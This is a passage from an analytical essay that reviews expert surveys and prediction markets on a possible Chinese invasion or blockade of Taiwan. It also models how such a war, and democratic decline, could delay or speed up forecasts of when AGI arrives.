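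Experts who look further ahead are gloomier. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed about 450 experts from 72 countries in autumn 2025 (Semafor, *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict*, 2026). Of these, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force by 2036 (TaiwanPlus, *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*), up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. Another world war was foreseen by 40% (Atlantic Council, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) had defined a world war for the previous survey as a conflict among great powers on several fronts. At least 30% of the experts therefore expected an attack on Taiwan but not a world war.

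| Source | Date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Between June 2025 and June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold | Between June 2025 and June 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
| US intelligence agencies | March 2026 | Invasion in 2027 | Not currently planned |
| US officials, quoted by Reuters | October 2026 | Invasion before 2028 | Unlikely |
| Atlantic Council | Autumn 2025 | Attempt to take Taiwan by force by 2036 | 70% of experts expect it |
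| Atlantic Council | Autumn 2025 | World war by 2036 | 40% of experts expect it |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Severe war by the end of 2042, if AGI is on track | 40% |

Unlike a market price, which is roughly a probability, the share of experts who expect an attack doesn't measure how likely they think it is. An expert who puts the chance at 55% and another who puts it at 95% both count as expecting an attack. If all 450 experts put the chance at 55%, the survey result would be 100%.

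Estimates depend even more on the choice of event. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023 and found that all of them rated an invasion as less likely than a blockade. In one 2022 survey of 64 China experts, 52% thought China was likely to use force short of an invasion within ten years, while only 8% thought an invasion likely.

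A crisis short of war is even more likely. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations gave at least even odds to a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026. But they gave at least even odds to 28 of the 30 dangers on their list, so the rating does little to distinguish Taiwan from the other dangers. China can also pressure Taiwan in ways that might never count as war. Mint's *China isn’t rushing Taiwan—it’s squeezing it slowly* describes the view of Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, that Beijing is trying to exhaust the island through air incursions, cyberattacks and a constant military presence.

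Experts have a poor record of predicting whether China will start a war. von Sydow found no public forecast that used a statistical model or started from how often comparable wars had occurred. He lists an American admiral who thought an invasion could come as early as 2022 or 2023, and a general whose "gut" feeling was that the United States would be fighting China in 2025. He concludes that experts agree China could start a war, but not that it will. The risk can change quickly. According to Mint's *Does the Iran war increase the risk of a Chinese attack*, from March 2026, China had reason to wait, but the war in the Gulf had given it a better opportunity.

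For an AI forecast, the relevant event is a war that cuts the supply of chips. A long blockade would count even if no soldiers landed, but the seizure of a small outlying island might not. Manifold's odds before 2030 imply a risk of 10% to 12% a year for invasion alone, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate implies 2.6% a year for any severe war. A yearly risk of 4%, between the two, is a guess, but the intelligence assessments of 2026 are a reason to prefer it to the market's higher rate, at least for the next year or two.

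None of these markets or surveys covered whether such a war would speed AI up or slow it down. The forum post's author thinks it would almost certainly slow progress, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree, but these are the judgements of only three people.

### A forecast that includes war

A simple model can combine a peacetime AI timeline with the risk of war. It needs three inputs:

- F(t) is the chance that AGI arrives within t years if peace lasts.
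- h is the yearly rate at which war breaks out.
- k is the factor by which war slows progress. If k is 2, two years of war bring as much progress as one year of peace.

The chance that AGI arrives within t years, allowing for war, is then:

P(t) = e^(−ht) F(t) + ∫₀ᵗ h e^(−hs) F(s + (t − s)/k) ds

The first part covers futures in which peace lasts for all t years, which have a probability of e^(−ht). The second adds up the futures in which war starts at some moment s. In those, AI progresses normally for s years, and then each of the remaining t − s years counts for only 1/k as much. A 4% chance of war each year corresponds to an h of about 0.041, which makes the probability of war about 15% within 4 years and about 34% within 10.

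In a hypothetical short timeline, the peacetime chance of AGI rises by 12.5 percentage points a year and reaches 50% after four years. In a long timeline, it rises by 5 points a year and reaches 50% after ten. Because the chance rises at a constant rate in both, the integral reduces to the average number of years spent at war, t − (1 − e^(−ht))/h. This is 0.31 years out of the first 4 and 1.79 years out of the first 10. The average is low because most futures contain no war and many wars start late.

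If k is 2, each year of war sets AI progress back by half a year. In the short timeline, the average loss is 0.155 years, which lowers the chance of AGI within four years from 50% to 48.1%. In the long timeline, the average loss is about 0.9 years, which lowers the chance within ten years from 50% to 45.5%. The date at which AGI becomes more likely than not comes two months later in the short timeline and 13 months later in the long one.

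If war started exactly one year from now, the short timeline's median would move from 4 years to 7, and the long timeline's from 10 years to 19. The overall forecast barely changes because such an early war is improbable. It is still the right forecast for a single best estimate of the AI timeline, but someone deciding how to prepare for a war needs the forecast that assumes one.

| Assumptions | Short timeline: AGI within 4 years | Long timeline: AGI within 10 years |
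|---|---|---|
| Peace | 50% | 50% |
| 4% yearly risk, k = 2 | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| 4% yearly risk, k = 4 | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| 4% yearly risk, k = 0.8 | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| 11% yearly risk, k = 2 | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| Risk rises from 4% to 12% halfway, k = 2 | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| 6% yearly risk, k = 3 | 46.2% | 41.5% |

If the chance of war is 11% a year, close to the rate that Manifold implied, war lowers the long-timeline estimate by ten percentage points. Leaving war out of the forecast would be hardest to defend in this case.

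The formula exaggerates the harm by treating the slowdown as immediate and permanent. Existing chips would keep working, so the gap in compute would grow only gradually. If normal progress resumed after five years, the long timeline's 45.5% would become 46.7%. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The forum post cites one report's estimate that other chipmakers would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and a prediction from a discussion that chip production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years.

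Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get a much bigger effect, since multiplying by their factor of 70% would lower a 50% chance of AGI to 35%. Most of the difference comes from their assumption that AGI would arrive just before the deadline, so almost any serious delay would push it past the deadline. In the example, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the period, and often arrives before the war starts.

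The same method works for real forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. With k = 2, a 4% yearly risk of war would lower a 50% chance of arrival within a year by only half a percentage point. If the war stopped all progress, the same risk would lower it by one point.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a longer timeline. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If his forecast assumes peace and rises evenly between those dates, the same risk of war would cut the 50% to about 48% and the 75% to about 68%. Alexander also thinks a worldwide shortage of compute from about 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. If it does, losing Taiwan's chips would do more damage, and k would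 be higher than 2.

### If war speeds AI up

If k is below 1, war brings AGI closer. At k = 0.8, a year of war produces as much progress as 15 months of peace, and the chance of AGI within ten years on the long timeline rises from 50% to 52.2%. War could speed up progress in this way if a government gave AI research priority and chip supplies continued. The effect might also depend on when the war began. If k were 2 for a war that began in the first five years and 0.8 for a later one, when AI did more of its own research, the chance would be 47%. Early wars affect the result more because they last for more of the ten years.

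A forecast that leaves out war could be far off if war breaks out, even if the forecaster can't tell whether war would speed AI up or slow it down. Suppose k is equally likely to be 2 or 0.8. The overall chance of AGI within ten years is then 48.9%, close to the 50% of peacetime. But if war breaks out within the ten years, the chance is about 37% with k at 2 and about 57% with k at 0.8. These two large errors mostly cancel out in the overall forecast, but only one of them would occur in any actual war.

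### If progress makes war more likely

The formula uses the same risk of war whether AI advances quickly or slowly. That assumption fits a war over sovereignty, but not a preventive war over AI. The table partly accounts for this by raising the annual risk to 12% halfway through each period. The chance of war is then 29% within four years and 57% within ten, but the forecasts fall by less than two more points because the additional wars come late.

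The bigger problem is that war would be most likely in the futures where AGI is closest. Suppose two futures are equally probable. AGI arrives after four years of peace in the fast one and after 20 in the slow one. Any war within the first four years delays AGI past the fourth year. If the chance of such a war is 15% in both futures, the chance of AGI within four years is 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5%. If the chance of war is instead 30% in the fast future and zero in the slow one, the average is still 15%, but the chance of AGI within four years falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

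A forecaster could therefore estimate the risk of war correctly and still be too confident that AGI will come soon. The link between AI progress and war also makes it harder to learn the effect of war from prediction markets. Traders could bet on the date of AGI if China invades Taiwan, with all bets cancelled if it doesn't, and a forecaster could compare the result with a similar market for peace. But if fast progress provokes war, an invasion would itself be evidence that AI was advancing quickly, so the market for war might show an early date even though the war was slowing AI down.

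### If democracy declines

None of these forecasts includes a factor for democratic decline, which could change both h and k. The risk of war might rise if Beijing stopped believing American promises to protect Taiwan, or if fewer people in Washington could restrain a president. The slowdown might be worse if the government drove away foreign researchers during the war, or milder if it could override objections and move chips and electricity to AI research.

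If democratic decline raised the yearly risk of war from 4% to 6% and k from 2 to 3, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall from 45.5% to 41.5%, and the chance within four years from 48.1% to 46.2%. If it raised the risk to 6% but lowered k to 1.5, the chances of AGI would barely change, at 45.8% and 48.1%, even though the chance of war within ten years would still rise from 34% to 46%.

Democratic decline would also alter F, the peacetime timeline, by affecting immigration, research funding and permits, and it could change the chance that governments deliberately slow AI down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing AGI, the same chance they gave war, because they expected people who feared for their jobs to demand action and governments to respond. A government that no longer needed to listen to voters might let development continue, so AGI could arrive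 sooner. But a leader who saw AI as a threat to the regime could also halt it without anyone's approval.
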